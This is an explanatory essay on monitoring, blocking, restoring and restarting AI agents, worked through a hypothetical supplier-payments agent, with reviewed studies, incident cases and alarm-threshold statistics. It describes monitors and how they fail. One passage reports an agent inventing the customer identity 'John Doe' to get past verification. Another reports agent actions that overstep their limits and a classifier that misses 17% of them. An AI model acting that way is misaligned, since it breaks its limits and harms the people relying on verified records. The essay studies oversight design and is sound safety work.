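Soundness and transparency do not require the agent to finish its task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They judge that blocking unsafe actions one at a time does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely, but they give the evidence for this their lowest certainty rating because the figures come from a single study in a narrow setting.

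*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action against the company's rules. If it rejected an action, it gave the agent a reason and the agent could try again. After three rejections in a turn, the system let the last proposal through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the monitored episodes.

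With GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden proposals, yet nearly every success involved at least one violation that got through. The agent completed about 21% of the tasks correctly, but at most 0.6% of all tasks without a single violation.

These figures do not show that blocking did harm. Without the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed none of the retail tasks safely, and it completed about the same share overall, safely or not, as it did with the verifier. The largest improvement was GLM-4-9B's in the airline tasks, from 0.7% to about 5%. The rate of safe completion was already close to zero and did not fall, although Dantas and colleagues describe enforcement as reducing it in their summary table.

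In many of the violations, the agent invented an identity. In one retail task without a verifier, the user was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task without ever identifying the user. Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier comes from an earlier tool result, but they did not test this check.

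When the verifier blocked an action, the agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of cases. In one airline task, the agent recovered as it should. It tried to change a customer's flights without checking the customer's identity, and the verifier rejected the change for that reason. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, confirmed the identity and finished the task. Larger models may well recover like this more often.

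In other conditions, blocking has made agents more successful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four short programs between the agent and its tools in a newer version of the airline test. Before the agent changes a record, the programs check the database and block the change if it breaks one of the rules they cover. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when the researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

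The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the rules forbid. The agent gets no error message, the database ends up wrong and the task fails. Such silent mistakes accounted for 78% of the observed failures. In the retail test, by contrast, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, and adding gates did not help. There, 40 of 64 trials succeeded without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

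Nearly all the improvement came from the gate that checks cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its blocks. A gate for baggage charges was right in only 2 of 42, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed it from a set of five gates. Both gates are deterministic, which doesn't guarantee that their decisions are correct.

Blocking an action can be all that a task needs. In one airline task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid, so the agent should cancel nothing. Agents with gates got this right in 16 of 16 trials, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. If the task still has to be completed after a block, the agent needs to find another way to do it. In a different task, GPT-4o-mini kept making requests that the gates refused, and it failed all five trials. A blocked supplier payment is more like this second task, because the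 supplier still needs the money.

Substitution can let an AI system continue its task. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers a language model while it writes a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Ray's theorem implies that substitution cannot make any more policies enforceable, but these results suggest that it can make enforcement interfere less with the task.

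### Checking the plan before the agent starts

A gate that looks only at the next action may let an agent walk into a position from which it has no permitted way forward. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to prevent this by checking the agent's whole plan before it uses any tool. The agent writes the plan as a small program. It consists of a set of stages, the tool call to make at each one, and the conditions that decide which stage comes next. An automated verifier then checks that:

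- every tool call meets the tool's own conditions, for example that a payment is for a positive amount;
- the plan has no dead ends, so that at every stage before the end, at least one of the conditions for moving on must hold;
- every path through the plan obeys the rules, including rules that require a later step.

Suppose the payments agent plans to ask the supplier about a doubtful account, then pay if the supplier confirms the details or correct the record if the supplier rejects them. If the supplier does not answer, neither condition holds and the agent is stuck. The verifier would report this dead end before the agent paid anyone, and the agent could add a branch that passes the case to a person after 15 minutes.

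In one set of test tasks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to check the result. An ordinary gate can block the write, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria's verifier checks that every path to a successful end includes the reading step, and the system checks again at the end of the task that no required step is missing. Because each task ends, the requirement to read the file eventually becomes a requirement to read it before the task ends, so a finite record is enough to determine whether the agent complied.

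If a plan fails the checks, the agent gets an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times. If the plan still fails, Soteria uses the best version and warns the agent about the rules it could not verify. A runtime monitor also checks every tool call. When it blocks one, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan for another way to proceed.

The plan checks also have a loophole. A plan may end at a stage that means "cannot proceed safely", and a plan that went there immediately would pass all three checks, because it calls no tools, has no dead ends and breaks no rules. The number of tasks completed therefore has to be measured separately.

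He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many steps. They compared it with the same models without a guardrail and with three existing guardrail systems. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without violating a rule, first with the best of those four alternatives and then with Soteria:

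| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Agents using Soteria violated no rules in any task, while every alternative had violations in at least 7% of tasks. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted violations using the same formal rules that the monitor enforced, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. Breaking a rule they had not written down would not have counted as a violation.

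The gains in completed tasks are better evidence, though they vary. Even if we ignore violations, Opus completed at most 70% of the airline tasks and 53.5% of the retail tasks with any of the alternatives, well below its results with Soteria. But GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks with one of the existing guardrails, the same as with Soteria, so Soteria's whole advantage over that guardrail came from avoiding violations.

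On Toolathlon, Soteria raised the number of completed tasks only from two to four for Haiku and from five to eight for Opus. Without any guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, ignoring violations, so compliance under Soteria meant five fewer finished tasks.

It is also unclear how much the plans contribute. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers started with simple unchecked plans and added Soteria's parts one by one. Checking the plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Adding reusable plans for common procedures raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the runtime monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, which would have shown whether the plan helps agents recover from a block.

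Planning is expensive in a conversation because Soteria makes a new plan each time the user replies. An airline task with Opus cost an average of $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97. The payments agent's costs would probably be closer to those on Toolathlon, since most of its blocked payments call for the same few steps and the company could verify one plan and reuse it.

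## Writing the restoration requirement

When the monitor cancels a payment to a wrong account, the company keeps its money, but the stored bank details are still wrong and the supplier is still waiting. If the monitor also paused the agent, other suppliers are waiting too. A restoration requirement for the payments agent therefore has to cover:

- *the state*, here the supplier's stored account;
- *the effects already caused*, such as money in a stranger's account and an unpaid supplier;
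- *the work*, if the monitor held payments or stopped the agent.

Each needs its own clause, because repairing one does not repair the others. Correcting the record doesn't recover the money, and recovering the money doesn't keep the next payment from going to the same wrong account. Work may also need restoring when there was no fault. If the monitor pauses the agent because of a false alarm, every record may be correct, but about 417 payments go unsent for each hour of the pause. A clause that applies only after a fault would not cover this case, so the clause about work has to apply whenever the monitor stops the agent.

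### Correctors

A component that restores the state is what Arora and Kulkarni call a *corrector*. Let X now be a good condition, that the account on file for a given supplier is right, and let Z be a signal that it is right. A corrector meets the detector's three conditions for this signal, and adds a fourth, *convergence*, which has two parts:

◇X

□(X ⇒ ○X)

The account must eventually become correct and, once correct, stay correct. The second condition rules out a monitor that corrects the record at noon but lets a nightly import from an old spreadsheet overwrite it.

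Other components need the signal to know when the repair is complete. Arora and Kulkarni keep the signal, Z, separate from the condition, X, for cases in which a program can check Z in one step but not X. For example, the payment software cannot establish on its own who owns a bank account, but it can look up whether the supplier has confirmed the account.

X should require that a correct account is on file and that the agent can pay it. If X only requires that no stored account is wrong, a monitor can satisfy it by deleting every record.

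In an earlier paper, from 1993, Arora and Mohamed Gouda studied the two parts of convergence, which they called *closure* and *convergence*. A set of acceptable states is closed if the system's own steps never lead out of it. The system converges to that set if it always returns there from any state that faults can push it into.

The idea goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's 1974 work on *self-stabilizing* systems, which reach acceptable behaviour from any state. His best-known example is a ring of machines that must take turns. Suppose there are four, and each stores a number from 0 to 3. The first machine may act when its number equals the last machine's, and it then adds one to its own number, going from 3 back to 0. Every other machine may act when its number differs from its predecessor's, and it then copies its predecessor's number. If all four start at 0, exactly one machine may act at any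 time.

Suppose a fault changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3 and 1, so that three machines may act at once. The first machine eventually holds a number that no other machine has. The others copy it one after another until all four numbers are equal and only the first machine may act. From then on, the machines take turns again. Arora and Kulkarni have checked a proof of Dijkstra's program by computer.

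The rules that run the ring also repair it, without any machine detecting a fault. A payments company can do something similar by asking every supplier to reconfirm its bank details each quarter, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. This also corrects errors that the monitor missed.

### Three kinds of tolerance

Suppose the specification is that the agent never pays a wrong account and that every supplier with a valid invoice eventually gets its money. Arora and Kulkarni apply the terms fail-safe and masking to whole systems as well as to detectors, and add a third, nonmasking:

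- A *fail-safe* tolerant system keeps the safety part, but may lose the liveness part.
- A *nonmasking* tolerant system may violate the specification for a while, but after finitely many steps the rest of its run satisfies it.
- A *masking* tolerant system satisfies the whole specification throughout.

Their program that reads a value from memory only once a detector has found it there is fail-safe. The nonmasking version fetches the missing value but does not wait for it, so it may return a wrong result first and the right one later. The masking version fetches the value, checks that it has arrived and only then reads it. The payments agent has three corresponding versions:

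| Version | What happens | Never pays a wrong account | Supplier gets its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The agent holds the payment until someone verifies the record | Yes | Perhaps never |
| Nonmasking | The agent pays at once; the monitor later corrects the record and recalls the money, and the agent pays again | No | Yes, in the end |
| Masking | The monitor verifies the record and repairs it if necessary; then the agent pays | Yes | Yes, after a delay |

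The fail-safe version suits a first payment of $500,000 to a new supplier, where a mistake could be permanent and a week's delay is only annoying. The nonmasking version suits a $40 payment to a long-standing supplier, especially if the most likely error is paying a closed account, because the bank will normally return the money. It works poorly against fraud, since the fraudster may have moved the money before anyone recalls it.

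The masking version gives the strongest guarantee, but it works only if the supplier answers, and verifying all 10,000 payments a day would be very expensive. The company can combine the versions. If about 100 bank records change each day, it could verify those before paying and send the other payments at once, recalling the occasional one that goes to a closed account.

The same agent can be masking under one specification and nonmasking under another. If the monitor always cancels wrong payments within the 30 minutes and a corrected payment always follows, the second version is masking for the rule that no payment to a wrong account becomes *final*, but only nonmasking for the rule that the agent never *issues* one. A contract that promises masking tolerance must therefore state the specification as well as the faults.

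Nonmasking tolerance also has a gap, because it concerns only the rest of the run. A monitor could correct the record, leave the money with the fraudster and still satisfy "from now on, pay only right accounts". The company can close this gap by keeping a list of wrong payments as part of the system's state and requiring that the list eventually becomes empty. But nobody can guarantee that a fraudster will repay, so the company needs a second way to take a payment off the list, such as writing off the loss after paying the supplier from its own funds.

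A drafter who wants masking tolerance can require the two weaker kinds separately. Arora and Kulkarni prove that a program is masking tolerant if it keeps the safety part throughout and always returns to acceptable states. The return makes the run correct from some state onwards, and keeping the safety part rules out an irreparable violation before that state. In their theory, what may happen next depends only on the current state, so the parts of the run before and after that state form one correct run.

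They also show that, when a program is built by adding protection to an existing one, fail-safe tolerance requires detectors, nonmasking tolerance requires correctors, and masking tolerance requires both. If a vendor offers masking tolerance for a product that never repairs bank records, the company should ask who or what repairs them.

### How many faults a promise can survive

Every promise of restoration assumes some limit on the faults. Arora and Kulkarni describe a program that receives the same value through three inputs, one of which may be corrupt. If the first input matches either of the others, the program uses it. Otherwise the first input must be the corrupt one, so the program uses the value the other two share. This reasoning fails if two inputs are corrupt. A payments company that compares its own record with the supplier's portal and the supplier's email has the same weakness,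 because a fraudster may control both the portal account and the mailbox.

On 1 August 2005, a restart based on such an assumption went wrong on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia. The unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, although the restart procedure assumed that at most one was. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements (Rushby, 2008, *Runtime Certification*).

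The timing of faults matters as much as their number. Restoration, like detection, depends on Arora and Kulkarni's assumption that faults stop for long enough. If a fraudster changes the account back after every correction, the account never stays right, however quickly the monitor works.

The company can make the assumption measurable by requiring, for example, that a record be right by the end of any four hours in which no new fault affects it. The monitor must not be able to interrupt the fault-free period, or it could meet the requirement without correcting the record, like the robot supervisors that never retried a failed move. If the monitor's own wrong corrections counted as new faults, a bad monitor could keep restarting the four-hour period forever.

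As with detection, each record needs its own copy of the requirement. With 20 faults a day, each lasting four hours, an average of about 3.3 records are wrong at any moment. If the faults arrive at random, all the records are right only about 4% of the time. A requirement that all records eventually become right and stay right would therefore fail, even though staff repaired each one promptly.

Repairs must also keep up with new faults. Suppose staff can correct only 18 records a day, in the order the faults appeared. Staff still reach every record, so they and the monitor satisfy "every fault is eventually repaired". But the backlog grows by two records a day, and after a year a newly faulty record waits about 40 days. Restoration therefore needs a time limit, as detection does.

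### Simplex and its fallback

Restoration often means switching to a simpler controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks its behaviour. If the complex controller violates a requirement, the monitor switches to a more conservative one, which steers the system into a safe state. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* presents this as a model for protecting aircraft whose software learns or adapts. Engineers can verify the simple controller and the switch by conventional means, without proving anything about the complex controller.

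For payments, the complex controller is the AI agent. The simple controller could be a short program that pays only suppliers whose account details have not changed since their last confirmed payment, and holds everything else. If 95% of payments qualify, switching the agent off for a day delays about 500 payments instead of 10,000. But the simple program cannot retrieve a payment once it is final, so the switch must happen before then.

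A switch can also fail to operate. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, on which two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. The computer chosen as healthier produced the right commands, but one of its faults prevented it from sending them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

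A switch triggered by the result would have been more reliable. Rushby suggests requiring the fuel pumps to run at least once an hour, which a monitor can check without relying on the computers' reports of their own health. The corresponding check for the payments agent is whether money is reaching suppliers.

Even a fallback that starts on time can do harm. Goodloe warned that several monitors may respond to the same problem with conflicting procedures. Suppose two monitors both detect that a supplier's payment went to the wrong account, and each cancels it and pays the supplier. Either response would be correct alone, but together they pay the supplier twice. Goodloe wanted monitoring tools to produce a proof that monitors do not interfere with the system, but did not yet have a general theory for this.

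### A harmful fallback: the Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Cruise had designed the software to reduce both danger and disruption after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and remain stationary in others. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultants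 Exponent:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid any contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph; its software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
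| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop |

The fallback did what Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact, but the situation was different. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, partly because the car's body hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera could see her legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. The manoeuvre may also have been unnecessary. Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings lists as a contributing factor a mapping error that kept the software from recognising that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

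The industry calls the intended result of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The taxi had already stopped, and pulling over made the situation much worse.

The taxi waited only a twentieth of a second after first stopping before it moved again, and remote staff connected about three seconds after that first stop. Koopman recommends a brief wait for their assessment, and argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including under the car. Waiting can also cause problems, because stationary robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco and got in the way of emergency services. Koopman suggests that criticism of these blockages may have influenced the design.

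The rule "do not move until someone has confirmed that it is safe" only prohibits movement, so a taxi that never moves again satisfies it. The rule also needs an obligation to act, for example that remote staff decide within two minutes whether the taxi can move safely, and send someone to the scene if they can't decide.

A different safeguard kept the taxi from dragging her further, by detecting that the wheel was slipping and slowing the car, although it did not detect the person underneath. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A fallback should have its own check like this, preferably one that does not rely on the judgement that started the fallback. For payments, a simple program could stop all automatic repairs if they send out more money than they recover.

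The company also took hours to understand what its fallback had done. The first videos the taxi sent to remote staff showed the collision but not the dragging, and the company's response team initially labelled the accident minor. Koopman reports that the first unambiguous internal message about the dragging came more than six hours after the crash. A restoration requirement should therefore specify that the people who have to respond receive a record of what the fallback did.

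Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's own assessment is that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. Parts of the Exponent report are redacted. Its timeline is still more dependable than these limits might suggest, because the most important facts in it are unfavorable to Cruise, which paid for the report.

### Containing and restarting AI agents

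An AI agent can lose one tool or one supplier at a time and keep working. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) uses this in proposing a series of increasingly severe responses. A monitor first slows down individual tool calls, then pauses the agent, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and finally uses a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. After unsafe behaviour, the agent may keep working in a restricted mode that lets it read and search but not change anything. Any suspect tool or data source stays in quarantine until someone validates it.

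If one supplier's bank record is wrong, holding payments to that supplier is usually enough. A full pause makes sense if many records change at once, because a fraudster may have access to the whole supplier file.

AGENTSAFE also calls for service levels: a maximum time to halt, a probability that the intervention succeeds, and conditions for recovery. In its example, a medical agent that tries to open patient records without consent must halt within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. With 20 faults a day, the payments monitor would fail about once every 50 days if it were 99.9% reliable. The example sets no figure for recovery, so an agent that halted in time and never worked again would still meet the example's requirements.

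Khan and colleagues set out a plan for testing the framework but report no results. The planned measures include how often an intervention halts or reduces harmful behaviour but not how often an agent returns to full work, which a company that adopts the plan should also measure.

Monitors will sometimes stop an agent by mistake. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every mechanism for interrupting an agent should come with a procedure for resuming safely if the interruption proves unwarranted. The proposal concerns large markets of interacting agents, in which automatic circuit breakers slow down or halt activity. A halt leads to an analysis, and full operation resumes once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. Overseers also have to track any work the stopped agent delegated, since other agents may continue it.

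This is also an untested proposal, and it sets no deadline for the analysis. If nobody classifies the anomaly, the halt never ends. The payments company needs both a deadline and a default for when nobody meets it. Resuming automatically would be dangerous if the alarm was right, while staying off indefinitely would harm suppliers if the alarm was wrong. As a compromise, the simple payment program described above can pay the unchanged accounts until someone decides.

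Restarting the agent also takes care. Suppose a false alarm stops it for six hours, leaving 2,500 payments undone. Staff may have made urgent payments by hand, and suppliers may have changed their details, so the agent must first reread the records and remove invoices already paid. If it then works at double speed to catch up, the monitor's alarms also double, from five an hour to ten. The reviewer can handle only ten an hour, so the queue would keep growing and some wrong payments would become final before the reviewer reached them. At 25% above normal speed, the agent needs 24 hours to clear the backlog, but the average time from alarm to decision rises only from 12 to 16 minutes.

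### Undoing what the agent did

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes reversal in its definition of *interruptibility*, which requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing harmful effects. This may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. For the payments agent, the company can correct its own records but needs the bank's help to recall money, so its contract with the bank is part of the restoration mechanism.

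Bengio and colleagues also report a stronger view from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, who say in their risk-management framework that the ability to stop an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its impact. The two organisations call for mandatory undo and rollback mechanisms that people or systems can trigger as soon as they detect abnormal behaviour. Google Cloud has suggested "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into groups that can be reversed as a unit. The Consensus describes these as emerging practices and recommendations, and gives no test results for them.

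The case for reversal is strong when an agent acts faster than people can react, because much of the harm is done by the time someone stops it. But a rule that every action must be reversible would keep the agent from doing much of its job. An email cannot be unsent, and a payment must eventually become final so that suppliers can rely on it. For such actions, the company can require a check beforehand and a remedy afterwards, such as a second payment to the right account.

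Undoing actions can also cause new faults. The agent makes about 70 payments in ten minutes. If the company groups the agent's actions into ten-minute bundles, reversing one wrong payment also cancels about 69 others, nearly all of them correct. Smaller bundles avoid this, but they may separate actions that belong together, such as a change to a bank record and the payment that relied on it. Restoring the previous version of a record may also be unsafe, because the supplier may have closed the old account. Rushby therefore gives runtime monitors two tasks, detecting trouble and checking that an attempted recovery does not itself violate essential safety properties.

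### A draft for the payments agent

The company might write its restoration requirement as follows:

- *State:* within four hours of a payment to a wrong account, a right account is on file. If an outsider changes the record again, the four hours restart. If the supplier has not answered by then, a named person takes over the case.
- *Effects:* the monitor cancels the payment before it becomes final. If it fails to, the company asks the bank to recall the money the same day. Once a right account is on file, the supplier gets its money within two working days, whether or not the recall succeeds.
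- *Work:* within an hour of any stop, someone decides whether it was justified. Until then, the simple program pays the suppliers with unchanged accounts. After a wrongful stop, the agent is back at work within an hour of the decision and has cleared the backlog a day later.
- *Repairs:* no automatic repair pays an invoice twice or overwrites an account that the supplier has confirmed, and the monitor reports every repair to the accounts staff.

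The exception for a supplier that doesn't reply would again let a monitor meet the requirement by never sending its question, so the monitor must send the question within 15 minutes of the payment. The named person also needs a deadline, or the case could stay unresolved indefinitely.

Writing the clause about effects is as much a business decision as a technical one. If the company pays the supplier before recovering the first payment, it may never get that money back. If it waits for the recall, the supplier bears the cost of an error that may have been entirely the company's. A monitor can enforce either rule, but the company has to choose between them before the first fault occurs.

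## Setting the alarm threshold against never intervening

The clauses drafted so far require the monitor to catch every faulty payment and never hold a healthy one. Real monitors make both kinds of mistake, so the company has to replace "every" and "never" with rates. Suppose the payments monitor raises an alarm on 90% of faulty payments and 1% of healthy ones. On an average day, it catches 18 of the 20 faulty payments and flags about 100 of the 9,980 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its 118 alarms are right.

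The inactive monitor is more accurate than the working one. It is wrong only about the 20 faulty payments, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The working monitor is wrong about 102 payments, so its accuracy is 99.0%. If a contract required 99.5% accuracy, the inactive monitor would meet the requirement and the working monitor would not.

### Why most alarms are false

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right *precision*. If p is the share of cases that are faulty, d the share of faulty cases that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

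precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The payments monitor's precision is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998), or 15%. If half of all payments were faulty, its precision would be 99%.

Many published tests use mixtures closer to the second case. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. They calculated that with attacks in only 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on what share of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. If attacks were as rare as faulty payments, at one in 500, the same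 detector would raise about 124 false alarms for every true one.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failing agents, but notes that 87% of its test runs were failures, so a monitor that flagged every run would have had 87% precision.

The requirement also has to state what the false-alarm rate counts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor with a threshold meant to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls, but 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. That rate may be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but it is far too high if each flag stops the agent. For the payments monitor, a 1% false-alarm rate means 100 wrongly held payments a day. If every alarm paused the whole agent, it would be wrongly stopped about every 14 minutes.

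### Pricing misses and wrongful holds

Whether 100 false alarms a day are too many depends on what they cost. Suppose a missed fault costs the company $5,000 on average and a wrongful hold costs $20, mostly in staff time:

| Monitor | Missed faults a day | Wrongful holds a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 20 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | 2 | 100 | $12,000 |
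| Holds everything | 0 | 9,980 | $199,600 |

The working monitor saves $88,000 a day, although 85% of its alarms are false. The inactive monitor is still a useful baseline because it costs half as much as holding everything.

The yardstick gives a limit on false alarms. Let B be the cost that the company avoids by catching a fault, and W the cost of a wrongful hold. The monitor costs the same as never intervening when its false-alarm rate is

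f* = p/(1 − p) × d × B/W

For payments, this is 1/499 × 0.9 × 250, or about 45%. The monitor could wrongly hold about 4,500 payments a day before the company would do better without it.

The 4,500th hold would cost more than the first, although that figure assumes they cost the same. One reviewer can handle about 240 alarms a day, and the monitor exceeds that once its false-alarm rate passes 2.2%. Above that rate, the queue keeps growing, held payments wait longer, and a wrongful hold costs much more than $20. The break-even rate is therefore an upper limit on what the company should accept, and reviewer capacity may require a much lower limit.

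The same costs determine when to hold a single payment. If q is the chance that a payment is faulty, holding it is worthwhile when q × $5,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $20, or when q is above 0.4%, so even a payment that is probably fine can be worth checking. The threshold should also depend on the amount. If the loss equals the payment, the threshold is one in three for a $40 payment and 0.004% for a $500,000 payment. The second threshold is well below the average fault rate, so the company should check every payment of that size.

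### The best attainable trade-off

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but also holds more healthy payments. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) shows that a monitor has the lowest possible false-alarm rate for its miss rate if it raises alarms in order of the *likelihood ratio*, starting with the highest. This ratio is the probability of an observation in faulty cases divided by its probability in healthy ones.

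Suppose the payments monitor has two clues. The bank's name check rejects 80% of wrong accounts and 2% of right ones, as before. The stored account also changed in the past month for 50% of faulty payments and 1% of healthy ones. If the clues are independent within each group, there are four possible observations:

| Name check | Recent change | Share of faulty payments | Share of healthy payments | Likelihood ratio |
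|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Yes | 40% | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| Rejects | No | 40% | 1.98% | 20 |
| Accepts | Yes | 10% | 0.98% | 10 |
| Accepts | No | 10% | 97.02% | 0.1 |

Holding only the payments in the top row catches 40% of faults. Adding the second row catches 80% with 2% false alarms, and adding the third catches 90% with about 3%. At the company's prices, holding a payment is worthwhile when the ratio exceeds about 2, so the monitor should hold the payments in the first three rows. This costs about $16,000 a day.

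A rule that ignores the order of the rows raises more false alarms than necessary. For example, holding every payment with a recent change, whatever the name check finds, catches 50% of faults with 1% false alarms. Holding every payment in the top row and a random quarter of those in the second also catches 50% of faults, but with about 0.5% false alarms.

Ray applies this result to gates that judge an agent's proposed actions. For any permitted miss rate, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of judges using the same information can beat. No monitor using only the two clues above can catch 90% of faults with only 1% false alarms, so the company would have to find a third clue to reach that target. The total-variation limit in Xu's experiments came from the same two distributions, but it caps the average of the two success rates, whereas this curve gives the minimum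 rate of one error for each rate of the other.

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms in the classifier that reviews the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to figures reported by gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With the full process, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. If one call in 1,000 oversteps, the full process is better than the first stage alone unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false block. The relevant comparison for the 17% miss rate is people approving commands by hand, which the classifier replaced. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier caught more of the dangerous commands in testing than people did.

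### Certificates that blocking everything satisfies

Suppose the monitor gives each payment a risk score, and the company wants a guarantee that the miss rate is below some limit δ. *Conformal calibration* provides one without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. The company takes the scores of n past payments known to be faulty, rounds (n + 1)δ down to a whole number k, and uses the kth lowest score as the threshold. The monitor holds every payment that scores at or above the threshold.

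The proof is by counting. If the next faulty payment resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The monitor misses the payment only if its score takes one of the lowest k places, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), at most δ.

When the company has few known faults, k is zero and no score is low enough to be let through, so the procedure holds every payment. The certificate is still valid, because the miss rate is zero. This happens with fewer than 19 known faults for a 5% limit, and fewer than 99 for a 1% limit. Ray had this problem with 23 language-model judges and a test set of only 35 violations, half of which went into each calibration. With a 5% limit, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted actions.

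The shortage gets worse if the guarantee has to cover a whole day. To keep the chance of missing any of 20 faults below 5%, the company could set a limit of 0.25% for each one, but it would then need 399 known faults. Ray also gives a version that treats a whole episode as one case. If each day is an episode, 19 past days are enough to avoid automatically holding every payment. However, the threshold then depends on each day's lowest-scoring fault, and may still be low enough to hold most payments.

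Certificates that limit only false alarms have the opposite loophole, because a monitor that never intervenes meets any such limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risks of false alarms and misses separately, but it concentrates on false alarms and covers misses in an appendix. A requirement should set both limits for the same threshold, for example that the monitor misses at most 10% of faults and holds at most 2% of healthy payments. If no threshold meets both limits, the monitor fails the requirement.

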